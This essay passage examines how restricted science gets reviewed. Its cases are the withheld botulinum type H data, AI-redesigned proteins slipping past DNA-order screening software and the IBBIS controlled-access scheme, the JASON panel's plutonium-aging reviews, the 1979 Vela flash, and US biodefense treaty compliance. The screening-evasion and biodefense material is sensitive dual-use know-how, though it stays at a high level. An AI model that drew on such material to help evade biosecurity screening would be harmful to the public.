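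University researchers had no more success in getting access. Andreas Rummel, of Hannover Medical School, asked for the sequence and says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson, who had studied the toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, questioned the discovery in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (Johnson, 2014), a letter to the journal. He complained that nobody could properly evaluate the claim without the materials. The editors replied that they had never meant to keep reputable scientists out and had expected Arnon to share. But they had already published the papers without requiring him to do so.

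### A government approval that never happened

Readers in 2013 had some reason to trust the arrangement, because a commentary in the journal said that a committee from several branches of the US government had reviewed the manuscripts and approved their submission. That would have made the officials intermediaries between Arnon and the public.

Federal officials had not recommended withholding the sequence, and they had no authority to approve the manuscripts. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, wrote on behalf of the federal health department that officials had discussed the work with Arnon but had never received the manuscripts. California's health department had told reporters that federal agencies were behind the decision. It admitted in April 2014 that this was wrong, but for about six months people who deferred to the government's judgment had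 been relying on one it never made.

The journal's editors took no part in the consultations, which seems to me a worse failing than agreeing to the redaction. They could have asked the agencies for a letter saying what the agencies had reviewed and advised, which would have revealed nothing about the toxin.

### Why the correction took so long

Once the CDC had the strain, its scientists needed less than a year to determine whether the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile worked against the toxin. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported in December that it did. Robert Tauxe of the CDC compared the toxin to the scissors on a Swiss Army knife. The scissors, which cut a protein in the nerve cell, resembled those of type F, but the handle, which antibodies recognise, was very similar to type A's.

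Susan Maslanka of the CDC and her colleagues published the full results the following June. As CIDRAP explains, the strain makes an ordinary type B toxin as well as the new one, so an antidote has to block both. A combination of type A and type B antitoxins blocked them completely, and combinations that lacked either one failed. Maslanka guessed that the Californians got a different result because they used an older military antitoxin that had lost some of its strength. That may not fully explain it, since they had reportedly also tried the types of antitoxin available from the CDC. Arnon later co-wrote *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2019), which describes the toxin as a chimera, or hybrid.

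Most of the delay, therefore, was the wait of more than two years for the bacterium. Leaving the sequence out of print did less damage than refusing to share the strain. A vetting system for dangerous bacteria existed, and other laboratories eventually got the strain through it, so the lack of one cannot explain the refusal. But nobody could set Arnon a deadline or overrule him.

California's health department said it didn't usually find agents of national security significance and, with no immediate threat, had chosen to proceed carefully. A cautious public servant might well feel that way, and Leonard Smith, the army scientist who badly wanted the strain, still respected Arnon's conviction. But if the toxin really had defeated every antitoxin, officials would have needed the strain even more urgently, so caution was a reason to share it with them.

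In a commentary that CIDRAP summarises, Paul Keim, who had chaired the biosecurity board during the bird flu dispute, was kinder about the journal's part. He thought redaction had been an effective way to spread the warning without the recipe. He objected to the total ban on sharing the sequence, which meant other scientists had to work it out again for themselves, and wrote that it was unethical to hold up competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, after consulting the CDC about the antitoxin results.

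Arnon worried that anyone could request the sequence under California's Public Records Act, and he encouraged the journal to publish an editorial that would help if the secrecy were legally challenged. His team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off computer hard drives. NPR later used the same law to obtain the emails in which federal officials pleaded for the strain. A stricter secrecy law might have protected the sequence better but also hidden the refusals.

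Keim suggested that in future a third party with no conflict of interest could hold such data, or that authors could withhold it under a sunset clause requiring its release after a set time.

### Giving the data to someone else

Ten years later, a group led by Microsoft researchers did something close to this. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for genes of known toxins and pathogens. Bruce Wittmann and his colleagues used AI to redesign proteins of concern and found that the software often failed to recognise the new versions. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, took early results to a workshop, where the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised the team against distributing the paper, according to The Tech (2025).

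The researchers gave their sequences to four developers of screening software before publishing. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the programs had missed hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences, but after patching each missed only a few percent. The main difference from type H is that the people who could fix the problem got the evidence first. The public learned of it in *Science* in October 2025, when most of the fixes had been made.

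The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the most sensitive data and controls access to them. According to Microsoft's description of the scheme at its launch, applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the data for, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Access is tiered by hazard, from low-risk summaries up to the software itself. The terms allow for release once the risk has passed, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

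The authors no longer decide alone which of their rivals may check their work. IBBIS now does the vetting, which answers the question raised in 2012 about who should do it. AIChE calls IBBIS a neutral third party. It is more neutral than a laboratory guarding its own discovery, but it isn't a complete outsider, because Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS co-wrote the team's related paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues). A sceptic who wanted the data to attack the study would be asking an organisation with some stake in it. Figures on how many people apply, how many IBBIS refuses and how long they wait would test the scheme better than its rules do, since the journal's editors had expected Arnon to share as well.

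Public-records laws generally don't apply directly to a private nonprofit, which removes one of Arnon's worries. But a reporter then could not use them, as NPR did in California, to find out about unfair refusals. Export control may be harder to avoid, because the bird flu researchers lost their exemption when restricting access disqualified them, and IBBIS cannot excuse its applicants from needing a licence.

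The reason for secrecy still applies, because the patches are incomplete (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). It is less clear how dangerous the gap was. The team used computers to predict which redesigned proteins would probably work but did not make them, so some of the sequences that went undetected may be harmless. Other scientists can investigate this without permission from IBBIS by running the same kind of test on safe proteins. Nobody outside California could do anything similar with type H until the strain arrived.

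## Independent scientists with security clearances: the JASON group

Nobody outside the US weapons programme can test the plutonium core of an American nuclear warhead. A member of Congress who doubts the weapons laboratories' reports on those cores needs someone else who is cleared to examine the evidence. Since 1960, this has often been JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances who spend part of each summer answering technical questions for the US government.

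### Who the Jasons are and how they work

About 20 physicists set the group up themselves, according to Finkbeiner's *JASON past, present, and future* (2011). It had 30 to 40 members when she wrote. It now has about 70, according to *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a May 2026 Pentagon contracting notice from Washington Headquarters Services. The name comes from the Greek myth and isn't an acronym.

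Newcomers join only if JASON's management invites them, and the management appoints itself. *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers* (Puzzanghera, 2002) lists the standards members described to its author: significant research, a tenured post at a research university, and a willingness to give up much of the summer. There was no comprehensive public list of members, and few of them mentioned the work on their résumés.

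A sponsoring government agency poses a question to JASON and pays for the answer. All of JASON's members hold top-secret clearances, and the sponsor's question gives them the need to know. The members then meet for about six weeks in La Jolla, California. They want specific, answerable questions, reply with equations and technical arguments, and refuse to advise on policy. Finkbeiner estimates that between half and three-quarters of the studies are classified.

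The members told her that their niche is classified science, which can't go through ordinary peer review. Small, isolated groups of government scientists do the work, and it can become unrealistic. One sponsor said that JASON was eager to pick apart unworkable technology. When the Pentagon wanted an electric rail gun for the army, JASON found that making it small enough for a tank would require too many implausible advances, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme.

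Outsiders can't tell how typical the rail gun case is, because JASON doesn't formally track what happens after its studies and sponsors mostly gave Finkbeiner hypothetical examples. JASON's work on nuclear weapons is the main exception, because Congress and the public have seen some of its conclusions and argued over them.

### How long a plutonium core lasts

A modern warhead contains a pit, a sphere or shell of plutonium that conventional explosives crush until a chain reaction begins. The pit is part of the primary, the bomb's first stage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that if the primary releases too little energy, the second stage fails completely. Plutonium is radioactive, and its decay slowly damages the metal from inside. The United States stopped making pits in quantity when its Colorado factory closed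 in 1989, so by the 2000s the effect of aging on pits had become a question for the whole arsenal.

The government had long assumed that plutonium would become unreliable after 45 to 60 years, according to ENN's *Study Shows Warhead Plutonium Long-Lasting*. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore tested metal from pits that were 15 to 44 years old, along with plutonium that they had artificially aged to the equivalent of about 65 years, and found no significant change in properties such as density and strength. They combined such experiments with computer simulations and records of old underground nuclear tests. They concluded that most types of pit would last at least 85 years, NNSA announced in 2006. (The National Nuclear Security Administration is the part of the Energy Department that looks after the warheads.)

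Congress had asked JASON to review the question in 2005. The group judged the laboratories' method scientifically valid and published a more optimistic figure than theirs. JASON wrote that most types of primary "have credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years as regards aging of plutonium". For the rest, the laboratories had proposed clear remedies or were already carrying them out.

JASON was judging the laboratories' work from samples, test records and simulations that the laboratories themselves had produced, so it could catch a bad inference more easily than a missing measurement. But unlike outsiders, the reviewers could see how much performance each design had to spare, and they summarized their findings in a number that a member of Congress could use.

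Congress was then considering two expensive plans, a large new pit factory and a new design called the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.'s Nuclear Arsenal* credits the finding with significantly reducing the pressure to resume large-scale pit production. A background article from the American Physical Society says the finding called the new warhead into doubt. Congress stopped funding the warhead in the 2008 budget. It had other objections, including the cost, but the case for hurrying was much weaker once cleared scientists had roughly doubled the expected life of the old pits.

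JASON had influenced nuclear policy in a similar way before. In 1995 it concluded that the United States could maintain its weapons without low-yield nuclear tests, and part of that report was declassified. President Clinton endorsed a comprehensive test ban shortly afterwards and signed the treaty in 1996. Mecklin (2019), in *Why did Defense end its contract with the legendary Jason group?*, attributes the signature partly to JASON's conclusion. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 despite JASON's conclusion.

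### Losing a sponsor, twice

JASON chooses its own members but relies on outside sponsors to pay them. For four decades most of its support came through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. In late 2001 DARPA insisted that JASON admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON replied that the three didn't meet its standards, and DARPA cancelled the contract, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002).

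DARPA's public explanation was that JASON had stayed too focused on physics after the Cold War. Members replied that nearly 40% of them had doctorates in other fields, and several told Physics Today that DARPA had wanted some control over the group's agenda. Both accounts may be partly true. A rule that members must be tenured professors shuts out most people who build computer systems for a living. But if DARPA had only wanted more computing expertise, it could have asked for it without naming three people and threatening to withdraw its funding.

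DARPA contributed $1.5 million, nearly half of JASON's budget, and other agencies also paid for their studies through DARPA. The group survived because a more senior Pentagon office took over, signing a $3.3 million contract in May 2002, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002).

The new arrangement had the same weakness. Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, quotes an official explaining that the Pentagon held an umbrella contract with MITRE, the nonprofit that manages JASON, under which any agency could order a study. On 28 March 2019, three days before that contract expired, the Pentagon announced it would not award another. It offered to pay for a single study instead.

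Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department now needed only one study and that the decision made "the most economic sense". The saving can't have been large, because agencies paid for their own studies and the House of Representatives later added just $3 million to restore funding for JASON's overheads. Aftergood speculated that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a part, but the officials who knew the reason wouldn't discuss it.

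NNSA kept JASON going in April 2019 with an eight-month contract. According to Defense Daily, the contract was worth $5 million and covered three studies, and NNSA extended it in January 2020 for up to a year. Congress meanwhile directed the Pentagon to use JASON "on an ongoing basis". The Pentagon still requested no money for the group, so the House added it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides*.

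In 2021 the Pentagon signed a new umbrella contract for JASON with MITRE, the only bidder, with a ceiling of about $47 million. HigherGov, a contracting database, lists plutonium ageing among the study topics. The Pentagon raised the ceiling in March 2026, according to Washington Headquarters Services' *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026). The period for ordering new studies was due to end on 27 August 2026, and in May the Pentagon began looking for a manager for the next contract. A separate order worth up to $7 million pays for running the group until the end of February 2027 (HigherGov, 2026).

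### Reviewing the agency that had saved it

NNSA's deal to keep JASON open covered three studies, including a new one on plutonium pits. By then NNSA planned to make at least 80 new pits a year, partly because the old ones were ageing. JASON was therefore examining the case of the agency that was keeping it open.

A Senate committee had asked for a full assessment, but the job was too big for one summer, so NNSA, JASON and the committee's staff agreed that JASON would write a short letter first. JASON delivered it in November 2019, with a secret appendix. JASON was more cautious than in the 2006 review and did not give a pit lifetime in years. It saw no impending problem, but warned that the computer codes might be unreliable for very old pits and that the laboratories had not given ageing studies enough priority over the past decade. It urged the government to re-establish pit manufacturing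 "as expeditiously as possible".

The NNSA sent JASON's letter to the Senate with a covering note in which it agreed with the letter's recommendations and mentioned the target of 80 pits a year (NNSA, 2020). The letter contains no production target, so a reader without a clearance can see that the scientists supported having a factory but that the target came from the agency.

The sponsor's rescue may have made JASON gentler, but the letter can be explained without it. JASON criticised the laboratories' research effort, and outsiders can follow its argument for a factory. New facilities take many years to build, and even on the best schedule some pits will be about 80 years old before anyone can replace them. Someone who thought the plutonium was probably fine could still want the factory in case they were wrong.

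Congress later commissioned the full study, which JASON finished in March 2026. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that opposes NNSA's pit plans, requested the unclassified summary under the Freedom of Information Act. NNSA released it in July with both pages of text blanked out. The group criticized the redaction in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026). The first released version of the summary, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), replaces the text with a citation to exemption (b)(5), which covers an agency's internal advice, not weapons secrets.

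NNSA reversed the redaction on 7 August. In the restored text, JASON reported that researchers had begun to observe some ageing effects after 2010, but that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes did not cast doubt on present performance. It also recommended establishing production capabilities that "may be needed" for future ageing problems. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, call the summary "far from revelatory", although Spaulding had led the criticism of the redaction. The redacted pages do not seem to have contained dangerous information, or even candid advice, that needed protection.

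Both sides then claimed support from it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) argues that little, if anything, has changed since 2006. This overstates the case because JASON did not repeat the 100-year figure and described effects that earlier tests had not shown. NNSA's supporters can point to the recommendation on production, but "may be needed" is less urgent than JASON's 2019 advice. Liang (2026) notes in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* that the full report is still secret. It presumably contains the estimates that would settle some of this dispute.

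The Agriculture Department had used the same reasoning to withhold a report unrelated to weapons. In August 2018 Steven Aftergood, who campaigned against government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, asked for a 2016 JASON study called *New Techniques for Evaluating Crop Production*. The study was unclassified, but in the department's final response the following March, its lawyers refused to release it, saying it was part of the department's private deliberations (USDA, 2019), and Aftergood appealed.

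JASON can write freely to its sponsor, but the sponsor largely decides whether anyone else reads the report. An agency that dislikes JASON's unclassified conclusions can at least delay their release by treating them as internal advice. In the plutonium case, the delay came while NNSA was asking Congress for money to build the factories.

### Does choosing its own members keep JASON honest?

The Federation of American Scientists argues that self-selection keeps a sponsor from packing the panel. It contrasts JASON with the Defense Business Board, another Pentagon advisory group, to which the first Trump administration had appointed political allies. JASON's refusal in 2002 is good evidence that this protection is real, because the members were ready to lose their main sponsor rather than accept its three nominees.

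Critics of such groups worry that members who invite their own successors will tend to invite people like themselves, and that members who have spent 15 summers with the weapons laboratories may come to share the laboratories' view of which questions are sensible. Mecklin quotes a *New York Times* review that lists becoming an insider with access to secrets among the early members' motives. In *The Jasons*, a review of Finkbeiner's book on the group, Panofsky (2006) describes a continuing conflict for physicists who take up national security work while trying to preserve their independence.

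JASON's record doesn't suggest that it simply tells sponsors what they want to hear. Its 2006 review weakened the case for a factory and a warhead that its sponsor wanted. *JASON LEP Study* (Lewis, 2009) reports that three years later JASON again found no evidence that ageing had made the existing warheads riskier to certify. Lewis concluded that this ended the argument for replacing them. These are only the published cases, though, and a sponsor would have no reason to draw attention to a secret report written to please it.

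JASON's members bring their own opinions to their work. A 1967 study by four of them found that using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam would be a bad idea militarily. One of the four, the physicist Steven Weinberg, later admitted that its conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning", and that he would not have helped to write it otherwise. His reasons were ethical, and the study left them out. It may well have been right, but readers would have been wrong to take it for a purely technical exercise.

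Self-selection also leaves the sponsor to choose the question, and because JASON refuses to discuss policy, it answers only that question. JASON can report how fast plutonium ages, but whether the country should spend more than $30 billion on a pit factory in South Carolina also depends on what the new pits are for. Nuclear Watch New Mexico argues that they are all for new weapons, in which case the age of the old pits hardly matters. Letting the sponsor appoint the members would make this problem worse. Outsiders can at least see the question once a study is published, but they would find it harder to detect a panel picked to favor the sponsor (the evidence on who should appoint and pay reviewers in general comes later).

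### The 1979 Vela flash

The best-known case in which cleared scientists may have been wrong involved a panel that the White House chose. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash of light over the far south of the Atlantic or Indian Ocean, like the one a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa. A confirmed test would have been very awkward for President Carter, who had made stopping the spread of nuclear weapons one of his main causes.

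Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked Jack Ruina, an MIT engineering professor and former head of the agency that became DARPA, to lead a panel of outside scientists. It included Panofsky and at least two men who also belonged to JASON at some point, Richard Garwin and Luis Alvarez. Press gave the panel three technical tasks: to look for other data that could confirm an explosion, to check whether the satellite had malfunctioned, and to consider whether something natural could have caused the signal. He did not ask it to consider who might have set off a bomb.

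The panel reported in May 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out. Its main technical reason was that the readings from the satellite's two light sensors differed in a way they had not for known explosions. This suggested a source close to the satellite, perhaps sunlight reflecting off debris from a collision with a tiny meteoroid. The panel also found no convincing confirmation from fallout or other instruments.

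Other people with access to the secret evidence disagreed. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Naval Research Laboratory both thought a nuclear test more likely. The laboratory had studied underwater sound recordings and found signals consistent with an explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. Carter had written in his diary that February that government scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test. The public could read a version of the panel's more reassuring report that summer, but much of the opposing analysis stayed classified for decades.

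In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish specialist in detecting nuclear tests, and Christopher Wright, an Australian physicist, concluded in *Science & Global Security* that the flash was a nuclear test. They drew on declassified accounts of the underwater sounds and on measurements of radioactive iodine in the thyroid glands of sheep slaughtered in Australia in the weeks after the flash. That form of iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so it must have been produced recently, and the winds could have carried it from the suspected site to the sheep's pastures.

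The case for a nuclear test is strong, though neither Israel nor South Africa has ever confirmed one. The panel was probably wrong, and the White House had an obvious interest in its answer, but that doesn't show that anyone chose the members to get it. The meteoroid explanation was a serious attempt to account for a real oddity in the sensor data, and a panel picked by JASON itself might have included several of the same people and reached the same view. The iodine measurements came from a university researcher's long-running study of animal thyroids, which no government agency could classify.

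## Treaty compliance review inside secret US biodefense programs

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves traces that outsiders can measure, like the iodine in the Australian sheep, but laboratory work on germs usually doesn't. Even someone with full access to the laboratory might be unable to tell whether the work was legal, because under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention that depends on the work's purpose.

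### A ban that turns on purpose

The first part of the treaty's central article bans making or keeping germs and toxins unless their type and amount can be justified by "prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory can therefore keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to grow more for a bomb. The second part bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". It has no explicit exception for protective work, though a lawyer can argue that the word "hostile" implies one.

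The treaty doesn't define defensive work, and its central article doesn't mention research. The Soviet Union and Iraq both insisted that their germ weapons programmes were defensive. A government with a truly defensive programme would say the same, so other countries can't use the claim to tell which programmes are defensive.

Quantities are easier to check than intentions, at least in principle, though the treaty has no inspectorate to check them. In February 2008, officials and outside experts from five countries met in Washington to compare how governments police themselves under the treaty. *Ensuring Compliance With the Biological Weapons Convention* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009) reports that one participant said a few grams of a new agent might have a protective justification, but tens of kilograms seemingly would not. Others thought that quantities would become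 a less useful sign.

### The three projects revealed in 2001

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, *New York Times*, 4 September 2001) described three secret American projects that copied steps an attacker would take.

The CIA began the first, Clear Vision, in 1997. It had reports that at least one country was trying to buy Soviet-designed germ bombs. After failing to obtain one, the agency built and tested a partial copy, using harmless substitutes for germs, to learn what damage a real bomb could do. The agency's lawyers concluded that the work was legal because the intent was defensive. The White House learned of the project only after it was under way. One of its lawyers then led an assessment by several departments, which also found no violation. Officials argued about the project's legality again after the tests ended in 2000, and this time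 the government reached no agreement. A State Department official maintained that the treaty forbids building even part of a germ bomb for any reason.

At about the same time, Pentagon experts built a germ factory in the Nevada desert in a project called Bacchus. They too used harmless substitutes, and they said they wanted to show how easily a terrorist or hostile state could build such a plant. Former officials said nobody had reported the project to the White House. Miller and colleagues say whose lawyers cleared the other two projects but not who cleared Bacchus, so it is unclear who, if anyone, had checked it against the treaty.

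The third project, Jefferson, belonged to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. Russian scientists had reported making an altered form of anthrax that could overcome Russia's vaccine. The United States was vaccinating its soldiers with a different vaccine, so it asked for a sample of the strain but never received one. The agency planned to have a contractor's laboratory make the strain to test the American vaccine against it. Pentagon lawyers said the plan complied with the treaty, and in September 2001 it was awaiting final approval from the National Security Council.

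President Clinton took a strong interest in germ weapons but was never briefed on these programs, according to officials who served under him. One conceded that somebody should have been responsible for checking whether such projects complied with the country's arms-control commitments. The CIA's spokesman said the agency had briefed National Security Council staff and the relevant committees in Congress, though lawmakers briefed on a secret program can do little about it in public.

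Clear Vision was the hardest of the three to defend, because the treaty's clause on weapons makes no exception for protective purposes. The CIA could reply that a device that lacked essential parts and that nobody meant to use was not designed for hostile purposes. That may be legally correct, but any country could make the same argument. Some American officials admitted that the United States would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had run the same three projects. Jefferson is easier to justify, because its purpose was to find out whether soldiers' vaccine works, which is clearly protective.

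The White House acknowledged the research the same day and called it purely defensive, RFE/RL (2001) reported. Other governments said little, according to Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (2001). The attacks of 11 September came a week after the article, so the limited response is weak evidence that those governments were satisfied.

James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, told the *Times* that the work as described to him was "foolish, but not illegal". He objected mainly to the secrecy. When a secret programme comes to light, he said, other people ignore the lawyers' fine distinctions and assume the worst.

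### Preparing an attack in order to study it

Leonard soon took a harder position in an article he wrote in 2004 with Milton Leitenberg, who studied biological weapons at the University of Maryland, and Richard Spertzel, who had worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory and for the UN commission that dismantled Iraq's weapons. The publisher put the article online 12 years later. *Biodefense crossing the line* (Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel, 2016) starts from a talk that Lieutenant Colonel George Korch gave in February 2004 at a Defense Department workshop on pest management. Korch, who a decade later corrected the record about the type H toxin, was then deputy director of the new National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC). For some weeks anyone could download his slides.

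Critics objected to some of what officials call threat assessment, meaning research into what an attacker could do. It can involve making dangerous new agents and studying how someone might spread them. The treaty forbids developing weapons, and the critics argued that a programme that takes enough of the steps involved in developing them comes close to violating the treaty or does violate it, even if the people running it mean well. If good intentions were enough, the test would be circular, because work would count as defensive whenever the government doing it said so.

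The Arms Control Association's *Biological Threat Assessment* also warns that other countries may respond to such research with programmes of their own, and that someone could steal the new pathogens or the knowledge of how to make them. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006) accepts that stated American policy was peaceful, but likewise warns that some threat assessment could prompt "defensive" weapons work elsewhere.

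Officials answer that a defender has to know what an attacker could do. A senior member of the Bush administration told Miller and colleagues that the projects were necessary to protect Americans against a growing danger. This argument has considerable merit, because nobody can tell whether a vaccine or detector works without some idea of what it will face, and intelligence alone had proved inadequate. American agencies suspected that the Soviet Union and Iraq had biological weapons programs but did not understand their full extent until insiders defected.

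Both sides accept some research on threats, but the harder question is how far a defender may go beyond the known danger. Participants at the 2008 meeting, including Leitenberg and Leonard, discussed a possible rule that making a new pathogen to assess a threat would break the treaty unless credible evidence showed that some person or group had already made it. Jefferson would probably have met this rule because the Russians had published their result. But civilian agencies such as NIH routinely support research that creates new pathogens for peaceful reasons, and the rule seemed to forbid that too. Participants also disagreed strongly over a proposal to require that work be critical to defence, not merely useful, because opponents thought nobody could measure the difference. One suggestion was that no strict rule would work and that governments should instead be as open as possible, which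 is difficult for a secret programme.

### The compliance group at Homeland Security

NBACC, a high-security laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. The department set up a formal treaty review in August 2005, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes how the review worked as of 2008.

A Compliance Review Group decides whether each project is legal. The deputy secretary of the department or a stand-in chairs it, and the other members include the department's chief lawyer, its head of policy and its under secretary for science and technology. The chief medical officer or the head of intelligence may join them. All of these officials work for the department, and the under secretary also oversees its research and set up the office that prepares the group's papers.

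Researchers first complete a yes-or-no checklist about their project's intent, agents and equipment. They also write a summary that explains the rationale, including any intelligence behind it, and lists quantities where relevant. Analysts use these to check about 150 projects a year and sort them by how much concern they might raise. The review group reads about routine projects in a briefing book and hears from a compliance officer about those that might look suspicious. For the most sensitive projects, the scientist or manager in charge also briefs the group, and every member must sign the decision. The group meets two or three times a year, or more often if necessary. It may also consider whether a project needs to be secret, and whether a legal project is too risky to be worth doing.

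Researchers at the department generally can't start work until this group approves, whereas the bird flu board could only give advice. If the members can't agree, the Secretary decides, but no case had gone that far by February 2008. The reviewers may have fixed problems early or seldom seen any. Outsiders can't tell which, because the decisions go into an internal archive and a letter in the project manager's files. The published account of the procedure mentions no public report, not even a yearly count of projects refused.

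The strictest American review covers the Department of Homeland Security, which ran none of the three projects exposed in 2001. The Pentagon and the CIA ran those. The Pentagon also spent far more on biodefense in 2007, $913 million compared with Homeland Security's $136 million. In 2008 each part of the Pentagon certified its own compliance and reported once a year to a treaty manager. Projects went ahead unless someone stopped them, and the Pentagon's review group met only on request. A Pentagon directive still leaves it to officials to set up such groups "as necessary". The intelligence agencies were still designing a review in 2008, and one of their guiding principles was that it should not unduly slow the research.

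The Trump administration tried to close NBACC in 2017 by proposing to end its funding. The laboratory then employed more than 180 people, according to Capital News Service's *Maryland lawmakers move to block Fort Detrick biolab shutdown* (2017). The House of Representatives restored the whole $60 million that September (Tradeline, *National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center Awarded Full Funding*, 2017). The laboratory was still working in 2026. That year's spending agreement provides up to $21.84 million for the FBI's role at the laboratory's forensic centre, according to a *Budget Brief* on the appropriations. In February, Infection Control Today (2026) reported that more than 1,000 samples from an illegal laboratory in Las Vegas had gone there.

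A subsidiary of the contractor Battelle has managed NBACC since 2006, and Defense Daily's *DHS Awards Battelle $481 Million To Manage Biodefense Center* reports a later contract lasting up to 10 years. Battelle had also hosted the Clear Vision tests, and the Pentagon chose it to make the anthrax for Jefferson. None of this is evidence of wrongdoing, but so few organisations do this work that it may be hard to find a reviewer who knows the field and has no ties to it.

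### Cleared outsiders

Canada shows what outside members could do. Its defence ministry has a review committee of three cleared experts from outside government. As of 2008, they were briefed on every biological and chemical defence project, including the classified ones. Each year they visited the laboratories, examined the stocks of agents and talked to research staff in private, with the option of meeting off-site. Defence officials chose one of the members as chair, but the chair filled vacancies from nominations by scientific societies. The committee published an annual report on the unclassified part of the programme. It judged whether the work was defensive and left formal judgments of treaty compliance to the foreign ministry.

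The public would learn from an American version whether a few people outside the department thought its secret projects were defensive, but would learn little about the projects themselves. Other governments might be somewhat reassured, but a rival that distrusted American officials would have little reason to trust Americans those officials had cleared.

The agencies would have to accept that outside reviewers had a need to know, and they have resisted less demanding proposals. At the 2008 meeting, many participants opposed formal review even by another government agency. They argued that it would be slow and expensive, and that staff would notice a violation anyway. Others replied that agencies have a conflict of interest when they judge their own projects, and that informal contacts had not always brought enough scrutiny. The record from the 1990s supports that reply, since the White House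 learned of one project late and apparently never learned of another. The workload is a fair concern, but outside reviewers could reduce it by concentrating on the most sensitive projects.

### Fuller declarations

Treaty members agreed in 1986 to exchange information about their biological activities, which they now do through annual declarations known as confidence-building measures. The aim, as *BWC confidence-building measures* quotes it, is to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* lists national biodefence programmes and past offensive or defensive work among the topics the forms cover. The public can read a country's declaration only if its government agrees.

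A fuller declaration could list each project's location, its purpose and the legal review it had passed, but other governments would still have to take the list on trust. The exchange of declarations had existed for about 15 years when Miller and colleagues revealed three previously undisclosed projects.

Many national security officials under both Clinton and Bush opposed wider disclosure because they thought it would reveal American vulnerabilities to adversaries. This is a good reason for keeping some results secret, such as a finding that a vaccine doesn't work, but a weaker one for not saying how many secret projects exist and who reviewed them.

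### Visits, and the talks in Geneva

Visiting experts could check some of this themselves by comparing equipment and quantities with the stated purpose and by questioning the scientists. They would learn less about paper studies or projects at undeclared sites, and they would still have to infer intent. Germany already involves foreign nationals at an earlier stage, as members of the scientific council that reviews its military biodefence proposals. But when officials described the arrangement in 2008, the German armed forces had only 15 to 20 such projects a year, and none was classified.

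By 2001 negotiators had drafted an agreement that would have required countries to declare certain defensive research sites and open them to international inspection. The Battelle laboratory chosen for Jefferson would probably have been one of those sites. President Bush rejected the draft a few weeks before the *Times* article appeared. Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason.

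Treaty members put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) notes that this did not change the mandate of the earlier negotiating group, so in principle the old negotiations could resume. The current proposal, which is much more modest, would create another group to discuss compliance and verification.

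At the BWC working group's August 2026 session, the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" arrangements, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie. By the end of the week, delegates had provisionally agreed on most of the list of topics for the verification group and all of the section on declarations. They had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the whole text. But the working group decides by consensus, and no country has to stand by the agreed paragraphs unless every country accepts the complete report.

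Some of the hardest disputes have little to do with secret laboratories. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out a dispute over export controls, which some countries see as a safeguard and others as a barrier to peaceful science. Iran and Russia had also raised objections in recent sessions. After the December 2025 session, CBW Events (2025) observed that one delegation's slow, detailed objections could reflect care or a deliberate attempt to use up the session's time, and that people in the room could hardly tell which.

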